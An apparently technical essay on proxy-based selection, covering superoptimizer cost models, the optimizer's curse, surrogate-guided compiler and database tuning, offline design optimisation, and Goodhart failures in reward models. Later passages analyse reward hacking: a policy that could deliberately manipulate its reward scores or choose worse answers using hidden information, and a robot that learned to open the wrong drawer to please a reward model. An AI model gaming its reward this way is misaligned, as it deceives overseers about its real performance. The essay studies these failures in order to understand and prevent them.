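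A sample of kernels for sorting five values had run times from 14.84 to 17.77 ms, compared with 16.20 ms for AlphaDev's. Instruction order affects AlphaDev's time too, since its routine ran faster after Ullrich and Hack moved all of its memory instructions to the beginning and end.

### How much timing the survivors adds

A simple statistical model gives a rough size for the benefit of re-ranking. Give each candidate a proxy score P and a true score T, with higher values meaning faster code. Measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

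T = r·P + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is a standard normal variable that is independent of P. The first term is the part of a program's speed that the proxy predicts, and the second is the part to which it is blind.

Write m(n) for the expected value of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. It is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. A search that picks the highest of n proxy scores gets an average P of m(n). It selects without regard to E, whose average stays at zero, so

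expected true gain of the proxy's winner = r·m(n).

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states this result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. It also gives the variance of the winner's true score, (1 − r²) + r²·Var(P_max). With r = 0.65 and 1,000 candidates, the winner is on average 2.1 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, give or take about 0.8.

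Because m(n) grows so slowly, a longer search is a poor substitute for a better proxy. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a Gaussian model of this kind to AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which ones to run. A judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge that is right 79.4% of the time and chooses from eight. The formula above gives the same result. Under the model, pairwise accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the two judges have correlations r of about 0.35 and 0.80, and 0.35 × m(907) roughly equals 0.80 × m(8).

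Now suppose that k survivors are tied on the proxy, as the 5,602 kernels were. They share the term r·P and differ only in E. If the measurements are exact, timing them all and keeping the fastest adds

√(1 − r²)·m(k)

to the expected true score. For k = 100, this is about 0.5 standard deviations at r = 0.98 and 1.9 at r = 0.65. Re-ranking adds most where the proxy is poor, because the proxy has then left more of the variation in speed undecided.

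The three-value kernels allow a check on the model. Excluding the few very slow kernels, the times at the reported ranks fit a bell curve with an average of about 6.9 ms and a standard deviation of about 0.34 ms. The fastest of 5,602 draws from that curve should be about 3.7 standard deviations below the average, or about 5.7 ms, and the fastest kernel measured took 5.8 ms. Timing only 100 randomly chosen kernels should find one that takes about 6.1 ms, which gives roughly two-thirds of the improvement over the average with under 2% of the timings.

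Survivors seldom tie exactly on the proxy, which makes the calculation harder because the candidates below the winner start from lower proxy scores. Nagaraja and David (1994) derive the distribution of the best true score among the proxy's top k in *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics*. For example, with a million candidates, 100 survivors and r = 0.65, the proxy's winner has an expected true gain of 3.2 standard deviations. Timing the 100 survivors raises this to roughly 4.5, which is most of the way to the 4.9 expected from timing all million.

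### What timing cannot recover

Re-ranking can choose only among the candidates it receives. In the same illustration, the fastest of the million programs has only about a one in four chance of being among the 100 survivors. The outcome is still good, because many other programs are nearly as fast and a few of them usually survive. With r = 0.98 the fastest program almost certainly survives, and with r = 0 its chance is one in 10,000. Statisticians have studied this risk for decades. *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate* describes a 1984 calculation by Yeo and David of the probability that the top s candidates on a proxy include the k that are truly best.

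In the competition example, a search that scored programs by instruction count and timed only those within 20% of the minimum, as STOKE does with its own cost, would have missed the faster program. Once it found a 13-instruction program, it would have timed nothing longer than 15 instructions, and the faster program had 29. The final timings would not have revealed the loss, because they would have correctly shown that the returned program was the fastest of those tested. Ullrich and Hack ran a similar risk with four values by timing only kernels that scored below 61.

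A larger k reduces the risk but requires more measurements. Even when a system times every correct program it generates, as AlphaDev-S did, the loss can occur earlier, because the proxy also influences which programs the search generates.

This matters most when the correlation is negative. Suppose r is −0.68, as for VarSort5, and the search reaches 100 survivors whose proxy scores are all 3.24 standard deviations above average (the expected best of 1,000). On average, these survivors are 2.2 standard deviations *slower* than a typical candidate. Timing them and keeping the fastest recovers 1.8 of those standard deviations, so the result is still slightly worse than a typical candidate. Timing 100 random candidates instead would have given a gain of 2.5. The proxy search therefore does harm that re-ranking only partly repairs. With a correlation near zero, as for VarSort4, the search is just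 wasted effort.

AlphaDev-S matched AlphaDev on the fixed sorts when Mankowitz and colleagues started it from a good routine, but it did worse on all three variable sorts. That contrast suggests that the poor proxy caused the difference, but doesn't prove it, because AlphaDev-S was also the weaker searcher. When Mankowitz and colleagues mapped the programs each system had visited for VarSort5, with similar programs grouped together, those from AlphaDev-S filled a dense circle around its starting point, while AlphaDev's were spread more widely. The researchers think AlphaDev-S gets stuck near where it begins, which would hurt it even with a perfect measure of speed. A cleaner test would run AlphaDev itself twice, once optimising length and once optimising latency, and time both results. The team did optimise the variable sorts both ways, but reported only lengths for the first set of programs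 and only latencies for the second.

The published figures at least show how different the two objectives are. The programs optimised for length were 36% to 45% shorter than the human benchmarks, while those optimised for latency were only 4% to 6% faster.

### Why the fastest reading is too fast

The calculations so far assumed exact timings. Real timings are noisy, and the candidate with the fastest reading is likely to be one that noise made look faster than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this happens with any choice based on uncertain estimates. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated.

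Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an estimate with a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures that a simulation error had made too low. With the true values spaced one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. At two standard errors, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

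For a superoptimizer, the curse has two consequences. The reported speed-up is too large, and the chosen program may not be the fastest survivor. To see how large these effects are, let s = √(1 − r²) be the true spread among k tied survivors and v the standard deviation of the timing noise. The readings then have a spread of √(s² + v²), and the best one stands out by

√(s² + v²)·m(k),

of which only the fraction s²/(s² + v²) is real on average. Take 100 survivors and v = 0.2. With r = 0.65, the winner appears to gain 1.97 standard deviations and really gains 1.84. With r = 0.98, it appears to gain 0.71 and really gains 0.35. A good proxy leaves survivors that are nearly equal in speed, so the final timings have to be more precise to tell them apart, and a careless last step can easily report twice the improvement it found.

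Timing the winner again removes the exaggeration, because the new reading had no part in the selection. It doesn't correct a wrong choice, though. That requires more precise timings of the leading candidates. Mankowitz and colleagues followed a similar procedure with AlphaDev, taking timings on ten machines during training and then benchmarking the finished routine against the human version on 100. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them. In the example above, this means multiplying each survivor's apparent lead over the average by s²/(s² + v²), which requires knowing how noisy the timings are.

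The size of the exaggeration also depends on the noise distribution. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves a worst-case bound without assuming that the noise is normal. For k independent, unbiased readings with the same standard deviation v, the best reading overstates the best true value by at most √((k − 1)/2)·v on average. For ten survivors, the bound is 2.1v, while normal noise among equally good candidates gives an average overstatement of 1.5v. For 50, the figures are 4.9v and 2.2v, so the bound becomes very conservative as the number of survivors grows.

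They also find that testing all candidates under the same conditions helps. In 448 simulated configurations of selecting language-model set-ups and classifiers, they compared scoring every candidate on the same test questions with splitting the questions among the candidates. For the same total number of questions, sharing them reduced the exaggeration of the winner's score by a median factor of 4.9. Some of that advantage comes from having more questions per candidate, which has no equivalent in timing, where every run of every program takes time. The rest arises because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together without changing the ranking. Similarly, timing survivors on the same inputs and machines, in alternation, would keep a briefly busy processor from favouring one program over another.

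## Surrogates learned from a few timings

When instruction count is a poor guide to speed, a search can use a surrogate fitted to timings. Engineers time some programs and record features of each, such as its operations and how it reads memory. They then adjust the surrogate's parameters until its predictions match the measured times. This is the compiler practice closest to training a reward model.

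Hand-written formulas and learned models go wrong in different ways. Once a search has found the shortest correct program, it can't reduce the instruction count any further. The count also ignores only a few known factors, such as branches, slow instructions and instructions that run in parallel. Errors in more elaborate formulas can be just as easy to locate. *Tensor Seeks Layout* (2026) compared one formula's ranking of memory layouts with measured running times, and traced most of the disagreement to data movement between a chip's main memory and its small on-chip memory.

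*NCCL-BOT* (2026) studies the formula that Nvidia's communication library uses to choose how graphics processors exchange data. The formula picked the fastest method in about 80% of 300 cases. Its choices lost 5% of performance on average, but at least 75% in the worst 1% of cases. In a separate set of 154 cases, its choices lost more than 10% in 19. In all 19, the formula used the wrong message size for the point where one method becomes faster than another.

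A learned model has no such short list of faults. It may have thousands or millions of parameters, and the timings constrain its predictions only for programs like those timed. A neural network fitted to routines that take 10 to 20 microseconds can predict two microseconds, or even a negative time, for an unfamiliar routine. Decision trees, which several compilers use, rarely predict values far outside the range of their training data, but they can still score a slow program as fast. *NCCL-BOT* trained a selector on measured cases, with the old formula's prediction as one of its inputs. The selector lost only 0.04% on those cases, but on larger-scale tests it lost 1.76% on average and at least 36.9% in the worst 1%.

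### AlphaDev's latency head

AlphaDev writes a program one instruction at a time. At each step, its neural network receives the unfinished program and the contents of the registers and memory after running it on test inputs. The network outputs a probability for each possible next instruction and a prediction of how good the finished program will be. A tree search uses both outputs to explore continuations, and AlphaDev then picks an instruction, favouring those the search visited most.

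Mankowitz and colleagues predict quality with two *heads*, separate output layers on top of a shared network. One head predicts correctness and the other latency. The latency head always trains on the measured latency of finished programs rather than on the network's own predictions. When the team optimised for real latency, two heads did substantially better than one combined head.

The search relies only on predictions, so AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. If that share applies to its largest search, of 12 million programs, it timed fewer than 240.

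Even with so few timings, AlphaDev can avoid settling on a program that only looks fast, because its search leads it to time the programs whose speed it overestimates. Suppose the latency head predicts that programs containing some unusual group of instructions are much faster than they are. The search then favours those programs, and the more strongly it favours them, the sooner AlphaDev finishes one and the benchmark measures its true latency. Training on that measurement corrects the prediction, so the search stops favouring them.

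Errors can last much longer when the latency head wrongly predicts that a group of instructions is slow, because the search then avoids that group and doesn't time it. AlphaDev may miss a fast program as a result, but the error doesn't put a slow one into use. The final benchmark against the human version also protects against any program that is still overrated at the end of training.

### Propose, time, refit, repeat

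Tensor compilers use a similar search loop. They generate code for operations on large arrays of numbers, such as the matrix multiplications in a neural network. The code depends on choices such as how to divide the arrays into blocks, in what order to process them and which loops to run in parallel. These choices can combine in billions of ways, most of which produce slow code.

Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ansor*, describe the historical example. For each part of a neural network, Ansor repeats four steps:

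1. Collect a starting population of new random programs and the best programs timed so far.
2. Mutate and recombine them for several generations, using the learned cost model to decide which ones to build on.
3. Compile and time a small batch of the programs with the highest predicted speed.
4. Refit the cost model with the new timings included.

The model can compare tens of thousands of programs in seconds, while compiling and timing a single program takes one or two seconds. Zheng and colleagues found that 1,000 timings, or roughly 17 to 33 minutes, were typically enough for one operation. They tested whole neural networks on three kinds of processor, and Ansor was the fastest or tied for fastest in 24 of 25 cases.

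The way Ansor fits its model would be risky without the loop. It scales measured speeds so that the fastest program for a task scores 1, and gives each program with speed y and predicted speed f the training loss

y · (f − y)².

The factor y gives more weight to errors on fast programs, since Ansor needs to find those. If the model scores a slow program with y = 0.1 at 0.9, the loss is 0.064, but if it scores a fast program with y = 0.9 at 0.1, the loss is 0.576. The training therefore penalises overrating the slow program only one-ninth as much as underrating the fast one, even though a search on predicted speed will pick overrated programs. Ansor can tolerate this because it takes only a second or two to expose each overrated program in a batch. A system that never timed its choices would need to penalise overrating slow programs more than underrating fast ones.

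Zheng and colleagues also show how quickly a cost model can fail outside its training data. They trained one on 20,000 complete programs, then had it rank the same programs with some of the decisions hidden. With nearly all the decisions hidden, it was no better than chance at picking the faster of two programs. Its accuracy rose steeply as the programs became more complete. Some earlier compilers used such models to discard unfinished programs. Ansor instead samples and scores only complete ones. AlphaDev does judge unfinished programs, but it trains its value heads for that task.

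The loop works only if the results fed back into it are true measurements. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a search can use a surrogate in any way to propose candidates, as long as it bases its conclusions only on true measurements. A bad surrogate then wastes measurements but cannot make those conclusions unreliable. They also construct a two-candidate case where a search records the model's predictions as if they were measurements. The search certifies the wrong candidate every time, without making any true measurements, because it counts the model's agreement with itself as evidence.

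Tensor compilers still use this loop. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) uses MetaSchedule, a tuner in the open-source compiler TVM, as a baseline. MetaSchedule uses a decision-tree cost model to propose programs, then times them in batches of 64.

Recent work has mostly improved the model inside the search loop. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Compiler World Models*, argue that models which read only the finished code are easily misled by superficial differences. For example, a compiler can split a loop of 1,024 iterations evenly into blocks of 16, but with 1,023 it has to add code for the leftover iterations, so the code looks quite different although it runs almost identically. Their model instead predicts how each optimisation step changes the program. With 64 timings for each method, its programs ran 1.37 times as fast as Ansor's on a GPU and 1.54 times as fast on a CPU. It roughly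 matched Ansor with a tenth of the timings.

The model of Pan and colleagues outputs a score for ranking programs and doesn't predict running time. *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* (2026) also trains models to rank, using them to choose among matrix-multiplication routines. It groups routines whose measured speeds differ by less than twice the measurement uncertainty, and by default trains its tree model on just two grades, which focus on the top of the ranking. The model therefore isn't trained to order slow routines or to learn differences that may be noise.

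### Errors on the candidates a search prefers

In databases, a more accurate cost model can make worse choices. To answer a query, a database such as PostgreSQL compares many possible plans, such as different orders for combining tables, and runs the one with the lowest estimated cost. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared PostgreSQL's hand-written cost formula with seven learned models. On an unfamiliar database, every learned model had a lower median error than the formula. Yet when the models chose the order for combining tables in a standard set of queries, none did better than PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL's plans took 510 seconds in total, and those of the worst learned model took 832.

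Part of the explanation is that the learned models had low median errors but large errors in the tail, and a search for the fastest plan tends to find plans whose running times are badly underestimated. The training data made this worse. It came from plans that an existing optimiser had selected, so it included few bad ones. Some data collectors also stopped queries that ran too long and dropped them from the data.

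A nested-loop join compares every row of one table with every row of another. It is fast when one table is tiny but can be extremely slow when both are large. If the slow cases time out, the remaining data contain only cases where the method worked well, and a model trained on them will select it too often. Heinrich and colleagues found that giving the learned models the old formula's estimates as an input helped considerably.

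*Accuracy Can Lie* (Chen, Gong and Chen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on whether refitting helps. The study covers 13,612 combinations of model, tuner, system and accuracy measure, where a tuner is a program that adjusts the settings of software such as databases and compilers. For tuners that keep measuring and refitting during the search, a model improved the result in up to 72% of cases, compared with searching on direct measurements alone. The model made little difference or even did harm for tuners that fit it once and then search on its predictions.

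The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of refitting, because the two groups also choose their final setting differently. A tuner that refits returns the setting with the best *measured* result, while one with a frozen model returns the setting with the best *predicted* result. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the final measurement.

Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate model often failed to improve the tuning, and under some conditions made the result worse in up to 24% of cases. *Data-efficient Performance Modeling via Pre-training* (2025) trained cost models for another compiler on small amounts of data, and suggests that the models' minor errors sometimes happened to send the search down a different path to faster code.

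### When no new measurement is allowed

When testing a new protein or aircraft is too slow, expensive or dangerous, the designer has to search using only a fixed set of past results. This is called *offline model-based optimisation*, and it resembles fitting a reward model once and then training a policy against it with no further human judgements.

The obvious method is to fit a neural network f̂ to the past results and then use gradient ascent, which adjusts a design in whatever direction raises f̂ fastest. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tracked the true score during the ascent and found that it rose for a number of steps and then fell. Measuring the true score would show when to stop, but the offline setting doesn't allow new measurements.

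Measuring the final candidates doesn't always correct for the proxy's errors. One task was to design the body of a four-legged robot using 25,009 past designs, the best of which scored 0.565. Ascent on a plain model produced 128 candidates, and the best of them had a true score of 0.293, just over half that of the best past design.

Trabucco and colleagues' remedy, the *conservative objective model*, lowers the model's scores in the places where a search is likely to go. Training repeatedly takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, which yields a set of designs that the model may be overrating. It then minimises

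½ · average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data + α · (average f̂ over the ascended designs − average f̂ over the data).

The first part fits the known results. The second lowers the scores of the ascended designs, and raises those of the real data so that not every score is dragged down. If the weight α is too small, the model still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search can never leave the data. The method adjusts α automatically to keep the gap between the two averages below a set limit.

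The final search starts from the best known design and takes the same 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training has lowered the scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several simplifying assumptions and with a large enough α, the model's average score for the designs this search finds is no higher than their true average, though the model can still overrate an individual design.

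Across seven tasks, which also included DNA sequences and superconducting materials, the conservative model averaged a normalised score of 0.985. A plain model scored 0.750, and an average of several plain models scored 0.852. The conservative model was also the only method to beat the best past design on every task. But these scores count only the best of 128 candidates, chosen by true value. The median candidate was worse than the best past design on at least three of the tasks, including the robot.

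Caution also has a price. On the superconductor task, the plain model's median candidate scored 0.476 and the conservative model's only 0.386.

### Designing chips from old simulations

In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to chips that run neural networks. Their method, PRIME, chooses among about 452 million designs that differ in features such as the number of processing units and the size of each memory. A detailed simulator supplies a design's true latency. PRIME learned from at most 8,000 working designs, deliberately chosen as the slowest from a random sample.

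Many designs fail because the software won't compile for them or the chip can't be built. Earlier methods discarded these failures. PRIME trains on them as examples of bad designs and raises their predicted latency, which avoids the kind of gap that missing timeouts left in the database models. It also raises the predicted latency of designs that an optimiser selects using the current model, much as Trabucco and colleagues did.

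After the search, Kumar and colleagues simulated PRIME's top 256 designs and kept the fastest. The table gives the median latency of five runs, in milliseconds, for each of nine applications. The evolutionary search could query the simulator while it ran, and was allowed the same number of working designs.

| Application | Best past design | Plain surrogate | PRIME | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
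| MobileNetEdgeTPU | 354 | 411 | 299 | 320 |
| MobileNetV2 | 411 | 375 | 207 | 239 |
| MobileNetV3 | 938 | 576 | 454 | 501 |
| M4 | 780 | 1,140 | 370 | 384 |
| M5 | 449 | 308 | 208 | 199 |
| M6 | 370 | 180 | 131 | 120 |
| U-Net | 1,333 | 763 | 740 | 792 |
| t-RNN Decoder | 890 | 136 | 133 | 771 |
| t-RNN Encoder | 585 | 150 | 131 | 865 |

The plain surrogate did worse than the best past design on two applications, MobileNetEdgeTPU and M4, even though its result was the best of 256 simulated designs. It beat the best past design on the other seven, often by a lot. PRIME never did worse than the best past design, and its chips were on average about 1.4 times as fast as the plain surrogate's. Most of this gain came from training on the designs that the optimiser selected. Leaving them out increased latency by about 27% on average, while leaving out the failed designs increased it by about 9%.

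Kumar and colleagues report that PRIME's chips were on average 1.54 times as fast as those from the live evolutionary search, but the two t-RNN speech-recognition models account for nearly all of that advantage. Without them, it is about 4%. The plain surrogate also did well on both speech models, so conservatism can't explain much of PRIME's lead there. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the live searches got stuck early, and suggest that PRIME could work better still inside a loop that takes new measurements.

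### Successors to conservative models

*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, 2025) divides existing methods into two families. One fits a surrogate and tries to make it reliable on unfamiliar designs. The other trains a generative model to produce good designs directly. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists recent examples of both, including surrogates trained to rank designs, diffusion models that generate a design for a requested score, and methods that learn from the paths of earlier optimisation runs.

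A simpler option is to keep the search close to the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each proposed wing is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects any wing beyond a fixed threshold. It then uses 60 further runs to test whether its limits were strict enough. Unlike a conservative model, this method does not change the predictions, but it excludes any good design that is too far from the training data.

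Ma and Zhao show that relying on a conservative surrogate requires verifying how often it overrates candidates. Suppose it overrates at most a fraction p of them by more than some tolerance. If a search picks the best-scoring of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − Np, the chosen one's true value is at least its predicted value minus the tolerance. If p is one in 10,000, this guaranteed probability is 99% for a search over 100 candidates, but zero for a search over 10,000. The fraction p also applies only to the kind of candidates that someone checked, and an optimiser that creates its own designs can soon produce a different kind.

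## Why a surrogate that is accurate on average can fail where the search ends

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that selecting on a proxy can fail, only one of which is that the search moves to unfamiliar candidates. They imagine a regulator who wants a high value of a goal G but can select only on a metric M.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

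*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are both normal with an average of zero and the same spread, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of only 2. STOKE's latency sum has this problem. The program with the lowest sum is probably fast, but the sum probably underestimates its running time. Likewise, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is usually good, but its score is usually too high. Measuring the true objective on the surviving candidates catches this failure, and re-ranking them recovers part of the loss.

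*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true objective no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change. VarSort5 is a likely example, since the search for short programs ended in a region where the shorter ones tended to be slower. Similarly, a language model trained for too long against a reward model can end up writing nonsense that scores highly. A final check exposes the problem but may not fix it, because all the remaining candidates can come from the bad region.

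In *causal* failure, the optimiser raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Instruction count and running time usually rise and fall together because both depend on how much work a program does. In the 28-instruction sorter described earlier, reusing code lowered the count without reducing the work. For reward models, Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy can then add length without adding information. Measuring the true objective shows that the gain is missing, but re-ranking the survivors helps only if some of them also improved on that objective.

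*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own goals who knows how the selection works. A superoptimizer has no such goals, but a contractor whose pay depends on measured speed might. A contractor who knows the benchmark inputs could write code that recognises them and returns stored answers, and a final timing on the same inputs would confirm the false speed-up. With a reward model, the second agent would be the policy, if it deliberately manipulated its scores. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned against extrapolating their results to more capable models. A final check catches this kind of failure only if the agent can neither predict nor influence the check.

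Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both can be right, because noise always does some harm by hiding the best candidate, but a developer who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink them, as Smith and Winkler propose, and so avoid being disappointed on average.

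### What a calibrated surrogate guarantees

An appendix to the paper by Aouad and colleagues contains a general version of this correction. Let T be the comparison data, R_i the true reward of answer i, and A the set of answers that are possible for a given prompt. Suppose that the surrogate equals the expected true reward given the data:

r̂(i) = E[ R_i | T ].

A policy sees T and A and picks answer i with probability π(i | T, A). Call its pick J. Then

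E[R_J] = E[ Σ π(i | T, A) · E[R_i | T, A] ]
= E[ Σ π(i | T, A) · r̂(i) ]
= E[ r̂(J) ].

The first line holds because the policy's choice depends only on T and A. The second holds because A carries no information about the rewards or the data, so E[R_i | T, A] = E[R_i | T]. The expected true score of the chosen answer therefore equals its expected proxy score, however much the policy has optimised.

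More optimisation therefore can't lower the expected true reward. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one allows, so the best achievable proxy score never falls as the budget grows, and with a calibrated surrogate the expected true score equals the proxy score. Scarce data alone doesn't change this. Suppose that rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the only data is one noiseless comparison. The calibrated surrogate gives the winner 0.56, the loser −0.56 and every other answer 0. If the winner is a possible answer to the prompt, picking it gains 0.56 on average. If it isn't, optimising leaves the expected reward unchanged. With little data, a calibrated surrogate is nearly flat, so optimising it achieves little.

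So a systematic decline needs a misfitted surrogate, as long as the conditions hold. In practice, each of them is doubtful.

Ordinary reward-model training doesn't produce calibrated scores. With only one comparison, the standard loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so an unrestricted fit would make the lead infinite, while the calibrated lead is 1.13 points. In real networks the lead stays finite because training ends and answers share parameters, but the loss has no term that shrinks the lead to what the evidence supports.

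The policy may have information about the true reward that the surrogate lacks. Measuring the true reward at the end helps the developer because it can identify the better of two answers with equal proxy scores. A policy with other aims could use its extra information to pick the worse one. If two answers both have a proxy score of 1 but true rewards of 2 and 0, the proxy is accurate on average, yet an adversarial policy could choose the answer with a true reward of 0 every time.

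The set of possible answers can also be related to the rewards and data. For example, users may mostly ask a model harder questions than those used for its training comparisons. The choice of what to compare must be independent of the rewards too. The data collectors for the database models described earlier violated a similar condition when they dropped queries that ran too long.

Aouad and colleagues also assume that the starting policy is "reward-blind", meaning that it does not favour answers for their quality. A language model that has learned from human writing and demonstrations is far from reward-blind. Suppose it gives answer X 90% of the time and answer Y 10% of the time, and a calibrated surrogate built from a few comparisons scores X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. Someone who also considered how often the model chooses X might estimate X's reward at 0.8. Full optimisation then switches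 to Y and lowers the expected reward from 0.78 to 0.60, although the surrogate's scores were correct given its own data. The surrogate's score for Y is accurate, but its score for the starting policy is too low.

### A good starting point in a vast space of outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy over an enormous number of possible outcomes, where the same gap can cause a much larger loss. The proofs begin with a calibrated proxy, called "coherent" in the paper, whose expected score matches the expected true reward. Both can still be far below the value of doing nothing in particular.

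Maximising the wrong objective can turn out worse than acting at random, because most conceivable outcomes are bad, while a random policy mostly leaves a tolerable world as it is. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there under a random policy. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function. They define catastrophe as any result below some threshold between the random policy's performance and the superintelligent robot's.

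Their simplest case assumes that each outcome is safe with probability p, independently of all the others, and that the agent can attain any given outcome with probability a. To make the final outcome safe with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · [ v·log₂(v/p) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. If p is one in a thousand and v is one half, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the total is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes chosen in advance supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 4 million comparisons. The factor 1/a is so large because the proxy has to identify safe alternatives for all the cases in which its preferred outcomes turn out to be unattainable.

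The independence assumption is easy to criticise because it implies that learning that one kind of blackout is bad reveals nothing about a slightly different one. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward and *a* becomes the chance of attaining the easiest group. If an agent could reach that group in one case out of ten, the requirement would drop to about 40 bits. They argue that a group may be no easier to attain than a single outcome, but this assumes that similar outcomes become attainable together. The theorem does not settle how well human values generalise across the outcomes an agent can reach, which is an empirical question.

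The result also applies only to unlimited optimisation of a proxy that the developer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, as long as some starting policies are better than others, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the starting point when optimised weakly enough.

### Small average errors and large losses

A surrogate's errors can seriously damage the result of a search even when they barely raise its average error. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and a reward model scores every ordinary answer correctly, with the best of them earning 0.9. One in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers has an undetected defect, so the model scores it 1 when its true reward is 0. The mean squared error over the starting policy's answers is 0.0001, which gives a root mean squared error of 0.01. Best-of-10 returns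 a defective answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always does.

Low prediction error therefore need not mean low *regret*, which is how far the final policy's true reward falls short of the best attainable. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits this general point to a 2025 paper by Fluri and co-authors. A low error does still protect against large losses under mild optimisation. If optimisation makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, it can raise the average absolute error at most tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001 in the example.

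For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula to describe which errors matter. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers whose proxy score is at quantile u of the starting policy's scores. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that V never falls as n grows if Q keeps rising all the way to u = 1. Best-of-n therefore doesn't need full calibration, and every score can be wrong as long as a higher score always means a better answer on average. But a surrogate can fail this condition only in the top 1% and still be very accurate on average.

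Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has completed its task. They had a simulated robot try to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, where chance is 50%.

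The overall figure is a weighted average over wrong-drawer failures and all other failures. About 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, so Robometer must have ranked successes above the other failures about 91% of the time. Most of these other failures made little progress, which makes them easy to recognise.

After training against Robometer, the robot's success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the first by 13.9 points and left the second almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues explain the difference with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β:

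π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β).

Any outcome becomes more common if it scores above the alternatives it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer only had to score above doing very little, not above opening the right one. Neither the reward model's overall accuracy nor the rising success rate would have revealed the problem. On a physical robot, the same training raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3% to 24.2%, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

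### Heavy-tailed errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the probability of extreme errors determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty used in RLHF offers any protection. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus error, and call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero.

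The central theorem of "Catastrophic Goodhart" states that, if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error rather than from true reward, that policy's true reward may be no better than the starting policy's.

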